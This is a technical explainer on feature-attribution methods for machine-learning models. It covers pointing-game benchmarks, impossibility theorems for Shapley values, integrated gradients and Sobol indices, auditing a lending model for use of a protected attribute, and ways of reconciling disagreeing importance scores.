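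The pointing game compares heatmaps with human judgement. People draw boxes around the objects in a set of photographs, and a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the box for the right object. The table gives the percentage of hits that Fel and colleagues report for two collections of photographs, Pascal VOC and MS COCO:

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
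|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Total Sobol index | 87.7 | 89.6 | 54.6 | 57.3 |
| Signed Sobol index | 89.8 | 86.7 | 55.2 | 57.5 |

Pointing at the middle of the photograph is right 69.6% of the time on VOC, so a hit rate near 90% is less impressive than it sounds. The 3.2 percentage point lead of Sobol indices over RISE is also uncertain. Petsiuk and colleagues measured 88.9% for RISE on VOC with ResNet50, which would reduce the lead to 0.7 points.

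The signed indices do better in three of the four columns. Fel and colleagues suggest this is because many of these photographs contain several kinds of object, so an unsigned index can peak on the wrong one. On a harder subset of VOC, using the sign raised the hit rate for VGG16 from 75.3% to 82.4% but lowered it for ResNet50 from 80.2% to 73.0%.

The presence of several objects can't explain that loss. It may occur because ResNet50 often recognises an object from any of several patches. Hiding one patch in the full photograph would then barely change the output, and a tiny accidental rise would be enough to give the patch with the largest index the lowest score.

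A high hit rate shows that a method can tell objects apart, if its map for "cat" peaks on the cat and its map for "dog" peaks on the dog. It can't show that the map describes the model, because a program that found cats without running the classifier would also score extremely well. A faithful method can also lose points. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road beneath them. A heatmap that correctly highlights the road counts as a miss. Fel and colleagues add that the game doesn't work when the classifier is wrong, which is often when people most want an explanation.

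The same problem arises in medical imaging, where the stakes are higher. Elangovan and Ting cite a 2022 study in which seven heatmap methods were all significantly worse than radiologists at locating findings on chest X-rays. The methods may have misrepresented networks that relied on the right regions, or correctly shown networks that relied on something other than the disease. A doctor would need to know which, but comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings can't tell them.

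## What impossibility theorems say about importance scores

Several recent proofs set limits on what importance scores can reveal. A proof can cover a whole class of models, whereas tests on a few networks can't show how a method will do on the next one. The central proof, in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024), concerns people who use scores to work out how a model behaves, for example whether a slightly higher salary would help a loan applicant.

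The theorem has three premises:

- The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the prediction minus the model's average output. This is the efficiency axiom under the marginal removal rule.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich, so a model can behave one way near the input and quite differently further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

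Suppose someone sees only the scores and has to decide which of two behaviours the model has, such as "a higher salary raises the output" or "a higher salary lowers it". Any rule for deciding has a lowest chance of being right among the models with the first behaviour, and another among the models with the second. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin already achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher total.

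### Three models with the same scores

A small example contains most of the proof. A bank sorts salaries into five equally common bands and adds points for salary to points for credit score. Three versions of its model differ only in the salary points:

| Salary band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Model Q | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Model R | −1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

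An applicant in band 3 gets 4 points for salary under all three models, and the average under each is 3. Linearity keeps the credit points out of the salary score, and completeness then fixes that score at 4 − 3 = 1. But moving up to band 4 would gain the applicant 1 point under P, lose her 4 under Q and make no difference under R. Someone who sees a salary score of 1 can't tell which model produced it.

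The general proof also uses models that are sums of separate functions. It starts with two behaviours near the input and adjusts the models' outputs further away until the scores match, so the class of models has to be rich enough to include the adjusted models.

Shapley values satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem isn't about disagreement between methods. In the bank example, all complete and linear methods agree on the salary score, but none of them can answer the applicant's question. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem differently, saying that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable.

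### Which measures the theorem covers

The theorem covers integrated gradients and Shapley values with a marginal removal rule. It does not cover conditional Shapley values, because they can share credit among correlated features even when the model is a plain sum. If salary and credit score are independent, however, the marginal and conditional rules are equivalent, and the bank example applies to both.

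RISE is not complete. It is linear in the ordinary sense, since the score for the sum of two models is the sum of their scores. But it does not satisfy the theorem's version of linearity, because every raw RISE score includes the model's mean output. Debiased RISE and the Banzhaf value fall outside the theorem only because they are incomplete for models with interactions. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, they equal the Shapley values, so the same counterexamples apply to them.

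Under a marginal rule, Sobol indices and HSIC calculated from masked outputs can't distinguish P, Q and R, even though these measures are neither complete nor linear. The masked outputs depend on the salary points only through their value in band 3 and their average. Both are the same for P, Q and R, so the three models have identical tables of masked outputs. Any measure calculated from that table, including RISE, must give them identical scores. If salary and credit score are independent, global versions of Sobol indices and HSIC can't distinguish P from Q either, because Q is P with the salary bands in reverse order.

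Measures that the theorem doesn't cover can miss differences between models that Shapley values detect. Subtracting the output of the three-patch model, 1.2A + C(2B − 1), from 4.4 reverses every effect but leaves the full image's output at 2.2. Hiding B now raises the output to 4.2 instead of lowering it to 0.2. The Shapley values change sign, but the Sobol indices stay the same. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel also stays the same, because the distances between outputs have not changed.

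Any short list of scores inevitably loses some information about the model. A model with 20 on-off features has 1,048,576 outputs, one for each combination of features. Someone who knows the prediction and all 20 Shapley values has only 20 equations for the other 1,048,575 outputs. A different measure would give 20 different equations, which might suit a particular question better but would still leave most of the model undetermined.

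### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to three tasks: describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding spurious features, and advising people how to get a better outcome (algorithmic recourse). A spurious feature is something the model shouldn't rely on, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Scores can mislead in these tasks too. In model R, for example, salary scores 1 although small changes to it have no effect.

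Their remedy is to define the task and then run the model on inputs that bear directly on it. They conclude that this simple approach can do better than many attribution methods that are more complex. For the applicant in band 3, one extra run with band 4 shows what a one-band rise would do. Larger questions need more runs. Testing every on-off combination of 12 patches takes 4,096 runs, slightly more than Fel and colleagues used for a complete Sobol heatmap. Direct testing can take more runs than a heatmap, but it answers the user's question.

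Random queries can also miss rare behaviour. If 1% of the changes under consideration would lower the output, 100 random queries have a 37% chance of finding none of them, and 300 have a 5% chance. More queries reduce this error, but they don't reduce the error from relying on a list of scores.

### Are the counterexamples realistic?

The theorem concerns the worst case in a class of models, and a bank is unlikely to train a model like Q. Interpreting a positive salary score as advice to earn more might therefore work well for most real loan models. It would work because people already know how salary usually affects lending, but that knowledge is least reliable when someone is checking a model for unexpected behaviour.

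Even in simple models, importance scores can often have the wrong sign for the direction of a feature's effect. In Kumar and colleagues' one-feature model, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², the Shapley value equals the output because the average output is 0. Its sign is opposite to the slope's for about 49% of people, those with x between 1 and 2.41 or below −0.41.

A better defence of Shapley values is that they measure something else. In all three bank models, a salary in band 3 does earn 1 point more than the average salary.

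### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reach a related limit from another direction. They treat an explanation as a simple formula that imitates the model on inputs close to the original. Someone has to choose which inputs count as close (the neighbourhood) and how to measure the formula's errors (the loss). Eight methods fit this description:

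| Methods | Neighbourhood | What the formula has to match |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, LIME, occlusion | the input with some features switched off | outputs |
| C-LIME (a variant of LIME) | the input plus random noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad, plain gradient | the input plus random noise, which shrinks to nothing for the plain gradient | slopes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | the whole input scaled down by a random factor, which stays close to 1 for gradient × input | slopes |

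KernelSHAP, LIME and occlusion differ in how they weight the masks. RISE, Sobol indices and HSIC are not among the eight. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) repeats the list of eight without adding RISE, although it classes RISE with occlusion as a method that perturbs the input directly. Debiased RISE with independent on-off switches could arguably join the eight, provided the formula may include a constant, because its scores are the coefficients of a best additive fit. Total Sobol indices and HSIC are not coefficients of such a formula.

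The "no free lunch" theorem of Han and colleagues applies to explanations that are formulas of a chosen kind. Let D be the smallest worst-case error that any such formula can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error on some other neighbourhood is at least D. This follows from the definition of D, because every such formula is wrong by at least D on some input, so its largest error is at least D on any neighbourhood containing that input.

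For the three-patch model, D is 0.5 if we measure errors by their absolute size, because the interaction between B and C prevents any additive formula from keeping its error below 0.5 on all eight masks. KernelSHAP's formula, 1.2A + B, is wrong only for masks that show just one of B and C, so an investigator who always hid or showed the two patches together would find no errors.

The theorem allows the second neighbourhood to be anywhere, including among inputs nobody cares about. It doesn't show that two common methods must conflict, or by how much. If the model is itself a formula of the chosen kind, D is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

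Han and colleagues ran experiments that are more informative about practice. They trained neural networks on 2,938 life-expectancy records and 9,871 home-equity credit applications, explained 100 test cases from each, and altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method is good, altering these features should hardly change the output. When they replaced the features with zero, KernelSHAP, LIME, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. As with deletion tests, each method tends to do best when the test alters inputs the same way the method does.

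To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose that when a model is as simple as its explanation, the explanation should recover it exactly. For a linear model of continuous features, SmoothGrad, plain gradients and C-LIME return the model's weights, while KernelSHAP and the other four return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They therefore recommend the first three for continuous data and on-off methods for on-off data. This assumes the user wants to know the model's sensitivity. A weight multiplied by a value is a good answer to how much the feature contributed relative to zero, and Han and colleagues note that a small change to the loss would make the other five methods recover the weights too.

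Their second argument against on-off methods is stronger. These methods compare the model's output only at a feature's own value and at its replacement. If a model outputs sin(πx), for example, the output is 0 both at x = 1 and at a baseline of x = 0. The feature therefore appears to do nothing, although the output falls steeply as x rises past 1.

### How simple does the model have to be?

Restricting the class of models removes some of these problems. If the bank's salary points must follow a straight line, a salary score of 1 for someone in band 5, two bands above the average, means that each band adds half a point. (For someone exactly at the average, the score is zero whatever the slope.)

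In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask in general when an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with a known class of functions, keep those that agree with the prediction, and then keep only those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation "informative" if this last step lowers the set's Rademacher complexity (a measure of how well its functions can fit random labels), and not if it merely rules out a few functions.

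By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. Gradients are informative for linear functions, but not for differentiable functions that may deviate even slightly from linear, because a small ripple can give the function any slope at the chosen point. Limiting the function's steepness and curvature makes gradients informative again.

Günther and colleagues' standard is about learning how the model behaves across the data, which is a different task from the one in the bank example. A gradient can be uninformative in their sense and still give the exact slope at one point. A score can also be informative in their sense without telling the applicant what a raise would do. Suppose the salary points come from a tree with a single split, and the applicant in band 3 again has 4 points and a score of 1. The other side of the split must then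 award fewer points, so no change in salary can help her. But the split could lie above or below her band, so she still can't tell whether a raise would hurt.

Günther and colleagues propose two remedies. Developers could disclose and vouch for properties of the model, such as a limit on its complexity, or they could supply explanations that hold for a whole region around the input. Günther and colleagues doubt that current local explanations are appropriate without such additions under the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. This is a legal opinion as well as a mathematical one, and it depends on how courts interpret the article.

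People can misread importance scores even when the model is linear. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that gradients, Shapley values, LIME and several other methods assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity the model predicts. Suppose one sensor records a patient's temperature plus an error caused by the room, and a second sensor records only that error. A model can recover the patient's temperature by subtracting the second reading from the first. The second sensor then gets a weight of −1, although its reading alone contains no information about the patient. The weight describes the model correctly and is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence about the patient's health.

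### Rankings when features are correlated

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends the negative results to comparisons between models. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can simultaneously be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up to the prediction.

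Faithfulness and stability conflict in the duplicate model, which has one version that outputs x1 and another that outputs x2. A faithful ranking puts x1 first for the first version and x2 first for the second. A stable ranking uses the same order for both, so it must be wrong about one of them unless it ranks x1 and x2 as tied.

*The Attribution Impossibility* avoids the impossibility by accepting ties, and it combines rankings from several models. It also includes a proof written for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A researcher who wants conclusions that hold for every good model of the data would be right to report a tie between x1 and x2. An auditor examining the one model that a bank actually uses does not need stability across models, and can rank x1 above x2.

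## Matching a measure to a question

An auditor who examines one bank's model and a researcher who compares many models of the same data can need different rankings of the same features. The right measure also depends on what someone wants to know:

| Question | Measure | Reason | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does this prediction divide into parts that add up? | Shapley value | The parts add up to the output with everything visible minus the output with everything hidden. | They depend on the removal rule, and a zero can hide effects that cancel. |
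| Which regions raise the score when they are visible? | RISE or Banzhaf value | Both rank regions by the mean output with a region visible minus the mean with it hidden. | The keep probability can change the ranking, and raw RISE scores don't put ignored regions at zero. |
| Which inputs never matter? | Total Sobol index, with independent inputs | It is zero only if changing the input never changes the output. | If inputs are correlated, it can be zero for an input that the model uses. |
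| Does the output's distribution change with this feature? | HSIC | With suitable kernels, it is zero only if the feature and the output are independent. | It can miss features that act only together with others. |
| What happens if this one feature changes? | None: run the model again | The new output is the answer. | Each run covers one change, and in reality other features may change too. |

Estimated total indices are rarely exactly zero, so someone has to decide how small an index can be treated as zero. By Jansen's formula, replacing an input whose total index is T with a random value produces a root-mean-square change in the output of √(2T) standard deviations. For a credit score with a standard deviation of 10 points and T = 0.01, this is about 1.4 points. That could mean a change of 1.4 points for every applicant, or 14 points for one applicant in a hundred and none for the rest.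 A bank that wants to simplify its model might accept either, but someone looking for discrimination would need to find the applicants whose scores change by 14 points.

### Auditing a lending model

Suppose an auditor asks whether a lending model uses a protected attribute that correlates with income. Applicants are split equally between group 0 and group 1. In group 1, 80% have a high income, compared with 20% in group 0. The auditor could be asking whether the model's output depends on the group column, or whether group membership carries information about the scores people receive.

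Two invented models show how far apart the answers can be. An "income-only" model gives 10 points for a high income and ignores the group. An "adjusted" model also gives 10 points for a high income, but subtracts 6 points from everyone in group 1. The Shapley values in the table are for an applicant in group 1 with a high income:

| Question | Test of the group column | Income-only | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
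| Does the model use it? | Change in score when only this entry goes from 0 to 1 | 0 | −6 |
| | Total Sobol index, columns drawn independently | 0 | 0.26 |
| | Shapley value, marginal rule | 0 | −3 |
| Does it carry information about the scores? | Mean score of group 1 minus that of group 0 | 6 | 0 |
| | First-order Sobol index, real applicants | 0.36 | 0 |
| | HSIC (equality and Gaussian kernels, width 5) | 0.078 | 0.026 |
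| | Shapley value, conditional rule | 1.5 | −0.6 |

The income-only model never uses the group column, but group 1 scores 6 points higher on average because more of its members have high incomes. Both groups average 2 points under the adjusted model, even though it uses the column for every applicant.

The auditor can test whether a model uses the column by changing only the group entry in real applicants' rows and running the model again. This takes one extra run per applicant, and any change in the score proves that the model uses the column. The total Sobol index summarises such changes over the whole population. Both tests must keep income fixed when the group changes, so the marginal rule or a fixed baseline suits this question and the conditional rule does not. A marginal Shapley value of zero for one applicant is weaker evidence that the model ignores the column, because the column's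 effects could cancel. If the column isn't one of the model's inputs, no test is needed, because the model can't use it.

To find out whether group membership carries information, the auditor can compare the two groups' results without hiding any inputs, but must look at more than the means. Under the adjusted model, members of group 1 score 4 or −6 and members of group 0 score 10 or 0, so HSIC is above zero even though the means are equal. This difference affects who gets a loan. If the bank lends to everyone with at least 3 points, it accepts 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. If it requires 5 points, it accepts nobody from group 1 but still 20% of group 0. An auditor who cares about decisions should therefore test the decisions as well as the scores.

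Conditional Shapley values mix the two questions. The group's value of 1.5 under the income-only model comes entirely from its correlation with income, while its value of −0.6 under the adjusted model reflects both that correlation and the model's use of the group column. The result also depends on how a measure treats interactions. Under the income-only model, learning an applicant's group first raises the expected score from 5 to 8, a pure effect of 3. Learning it after income adds nothing, so the full effect is zero.

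Fumagalli and colleagues found the same pattern in a fitted model with four features, one of which was noise absent from the true formula. When the features had a correlation of 0.9, the noise feature's pure effect under the conditional rule was about as large as the others', but all the full effects were small. An auditor looking for a proxy would therefore find it with the pure effect but could miss it with the full effect.

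The auditor may also want to know whether the model treats people with the same income differently. That requires comparing the groups within each income level. The gap is then zero for the income-only model and −6 for the adjusted one. The auditor can't tell from these numbers alone whether the lender has broken the law, because rules on discrimination can concern the use of an attribute, the results for each group, or both.

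### Published guidance

Fumagalli and colleagues reduce the choice of a score to four questions:

- Does the explanation concern one prediction or the model's general behaviour?
- Does it score single features, groups of features, or interactions?
- Should the removal rule ignore the data's distribution (a fixed baseline), use part of it (marginal) or respect it fully (conditional)?
- Should a score include none, part or all of a feature's interactions?

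Both auditors are asking about the model's general behaviour and about a single feature. The auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the group column needs the marginal rule and all interactions, and therefore the total Sobol index. The one who wants to know what information the column carries needs the conditional rule and no interactions, and therefore the first-order index.

The answers also determine how many masked outputs are needed. With 14 columns, the pure and full effects need 30, while exact Shapley values need 16,384, which other scores can reuse. The scheme doesn't cover every question in the table above. Its global scores measure variance or error, so they don't include HSIC, and Fumagalli and colleagues say it leaves out counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a different result.

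Scientists often want to learn about the world rather than the model. A doctor might train a model on blood tests to find out which substances are linked to a disease. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, distinguish three questions the doctor could ask about a substance: whether it is associated with the disease, whether it adds information once all the other measurements are known, and whether it adds information to a particular group of measurements. They warn that the doctor cannot answer more than one of these questions with a single importance score.

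Their warning applies even to permutation importance, a popular score that shuffles one column and measures how much the model's error rises. Suppose x2 is a copy of x1, neither has anything to do with the outcome, and the model outputs x1 − x2. On unshuffled data the output is always zero, the best possible prediction if the outcome averages zero. Shuffling x1 breaks the match between the columns and raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3, so x1 appears important. In a simulation, a linear model trained on near-copies of this kind also included such a term, 0.36x1 − 0.36x2, and permutation importance assigned importance to both features.

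If the doctor only wants to know whether a substance is associated with the disease, Ewald and colleagues suggest testing the data directly, without a model, for example with HSIC. To find out whether a substance adds information to all the others, the doctor can retrain the model without it, or shuffle its values in a way that preserves their relationship with the other measurements, and see whether the error rises. None of these scores is enough if the doctor wants to treat the disease, because a symptom can predict a disease without causing it.

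Reyero Lobo (2025), in *A principled framework for comparing Variable Importance*, recommends choosing the goal and the theoretical quantity before the estimation method. For example, under squared error, retraining without a feature and conditional shuffling can both estimate the same total Sobol index, up to a constant factor. Any other disagreement between them then comes from estimation error, not from different ideas of importance.

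He also proposes a minimum requirement, that a feature should score zero if and only if it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. The total Sobol index doesn't always meet this requirement, although his slides list it as doing so. Ewald and colleagues give a counterexample in which a feature affects the spread of the outcome but not its average. The best model under squared error doesn't use that feature, so its total index is zero even though it carries information. Conditional Shapley scores also fail the requirement, because they can be nonzero for a feature that only duplicates another.

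Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attribution scores. It covers the model and the output being explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline and removal rule, the sampling method and its error, the axioms the scores satisfy, test results, and the method's known weaknesses in that setting. In their example, a report on a credit-risk model with 14 columns states that the scores explain the probability of default, that the marginal rule draws on 1,000 reference applicants, and that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. A reader can tell from these details that the scores describe how the model uses its columns and might differ under a conditional rule.

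Alongside the checklist, Sarpong and Commey give a procedure for investigating a disagreement between two methods:

1. Check that both explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their removal rules and baselines.
3. Measure each method's sampling error against a much longer run.
4. Report a real disagreement only if these checks don't explain the difference.

A RISE heatmap and a Sobol heatmap made with their published settings would fail at step 1 because their grids have different patches. Two methods that pass every check can still disagree because they define importance differently, as Shapley values and total Sobol indices do on the three-patch model. The procedure therefore finds avoidable differences but can't determine which definition to use.

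Sarpong and Commey also argue that when methods with different removal rules disagree, the disagreement reflects the rules and not the model. This is a sensible warning against blaming the model too quickly, but such a disagreement can still be useful. In the lending example, the gap between the income-only model's marginal and conditional scores shows that group membership is a proxy for income.

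### Splitting the inputs until explanations agree

To find regions where pure and full effects agree under the marginal rule, GRANITE, the method by Herbinger and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Take N rows of data. For each feature, combine its value from every row with the other features' values from every row, and run the model on all N² combinations. These outputs serve both for showing the feature alone and for hiding it alone, so one table per feature is enough.
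2. Calculate the pure and full effects of every feature for each row, and add up the squared differences between them.
3. Try splitting the rows at up to 40 points along each feature. For each possible split, recalculate the effects on both sides, using only rows from the same side as replacements. Keep the split that leaves the least disagreement.
4. Repeat within each side, down to a chosen depth or until a region would have fewer than 20 rows.
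5. Undo splits that reduced the disagreement too little to justify an extra region.

Most of the model runs happen in step 1. With ten features and the 1,000 rows that Herbinger and colleagues used, there are 10 million combinations, and memory use grows with the square of the number of rows. Trying the splits then requires no new runs, because the algorithm only averages different parts of the tables.

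An investigator can also keep interactions between pairs of features and remove only the more complex ones. In the bicycle-rental data, this split the data into working and non-working days, with a separate chart for each region showing how hour and temperature act together. This keeps the number of regions small, but the reader has to understand a joint effect instead of a single score per feature.

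The three-patch model, 1.2A + C(2B − 1), shows a problem with using agreement as the goal. Take the eight masks as the data and let a coin toss replace a hidden switch. Splitting by B gives the formula 1.2A + C when B is visible and 1.2A − C when it is hidden. Splitting by C gives 1.2A + 2B − 1 when C is visible and 1.2A when it is hidden. No region has any interactions left, so pure and full effects agree completely after either split. For the full image, the scores are:

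| Scores for the full image | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split, pure effects | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No split, full effects | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Split by B, pure and full effects | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Split by C, pure and full effects | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

Both splits reduce the disagreement to zero with two regions, so nothing in the algorithm favors either one. But B ranks last under one split and first under the other. Each set of scores is correct for its region, but someone who saw only the scores could draw opposite conclusions about B depending on the split.

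### Averaging methods and training for agreement

Another proposal is to combine the methods' results. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) converts each method's scores to ranks and averages them, giving more weight to methods that align with the others. One way to measure alignment is to count the top features that two methods share. Another is to find the cases whose explanations are most similar under one method and check whether they are also similar under the other. The weights rest on the assumption that a method deserves more confidence when its results agree with those of other methods.

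On the three-patch model, five of the seven measures rank A first and two rank B first. Averaging the ranks puts A first, with 1.29 to B's 1.71. Weighting each measure by the number of others that share its top patch widens A's lead. Each measure that ranks A first gets a weight of four and each that ranks B first gets a weight of one, which changes the averages to 1.09 and 1.91. But if the user wants to know which patch would lower the output most if removed from the full image, the answer is B, which only two measures rank first.

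The majority also depends on which measures are included. In the four-patch model, 0.3D + ABC, four measures rank D first and three rank A, B and C first. Two of the four are RISE and the Banzhaf value, which must give the same ranking here, so counting them as one measure would produce a tie.

An average of different scores can have a clear meaning. If no interaction involves more than two features, the average of a feature's pure and full effects equals its Shapley value. In the three-patch model, B's effects of 0 and 2 average to 1, and C's effects of −1 and 1 average to 0. Averaging repeated runs of one method also makes sense, because it reduces sampling noise. But an average of ranks from RISE, HSIC and Shapley values has no such interpretation, so it is hard to say what it measures.

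Pirie and colleagues test their consensus scores by using them as feature weights in a classifier that predicts from the most similar known cases, and measuring how its performance changes. They report that their approach captures disagreement more precisely than simpler overlap measures, especially for local explanations. This test can show that the highly ranked features are useful for prediction, but not that the original model uses them. The model could ignore an exact copy of a feature it uses, and the copy would still be just as useful to the classifier.

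A third approach is to change the model. In 2023, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed training a network with a penalty for disagreement between two attribution methods. A network can reduce this penalty by relying less on interactions, which could make it easier to explain. How much accuracy it loses depends on how much the interactions matter. The method doesn't help an auditor who needs to explain decisions already made, because it trains a new model.

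### Does agreement mean that the scores are right?

Agreement between measures is useful evidence, because if a feature ranks first under several removal rules and several ways of treating interactions, that result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice among them. Pure effects, Shapley values and full effects differ only if features interact or are correlated, so a large gap between them is a reliable sign that a single list of scores leaves something out.

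Agreement between measures is much weaker evidence that nothing has been missed. Suppose another model has three patches and outputs A(B − C). Revealing A adds 1 if only B is visible, subtracts 1 if only C is visible, and otherwise changes nothing. A's pure effect, Shapley value, Banzhaf value and full effect are all zero, as is its debiased RISE score at a keep probability of 1/2. A user who computed all five would probably conclude that A doesn't affect the output. Yet the output is always zero without A, and A's total Sobol index is 0.5, the same as B's and C's.

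The methods agree here because they all average or compare effects in ways that let positive and negative ones cancel. Methods can also agree because they share a removal rule. For example, methods that hide patches with black all tend to miss a black object. Adding methods with the same weakness makes the agreement look more convincing but does not make it stronger evidence. It is more useful to add a test that could easily give a different result, such as a total Sobol index after several Shapley-style scores, or a second baseline after several tests with black.

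Running the model is an even better check. For A(B − C), the output is 1 with only A and B visible and 0 with only B visible, so two runs show that A has an effect despite the unanimous zeros.
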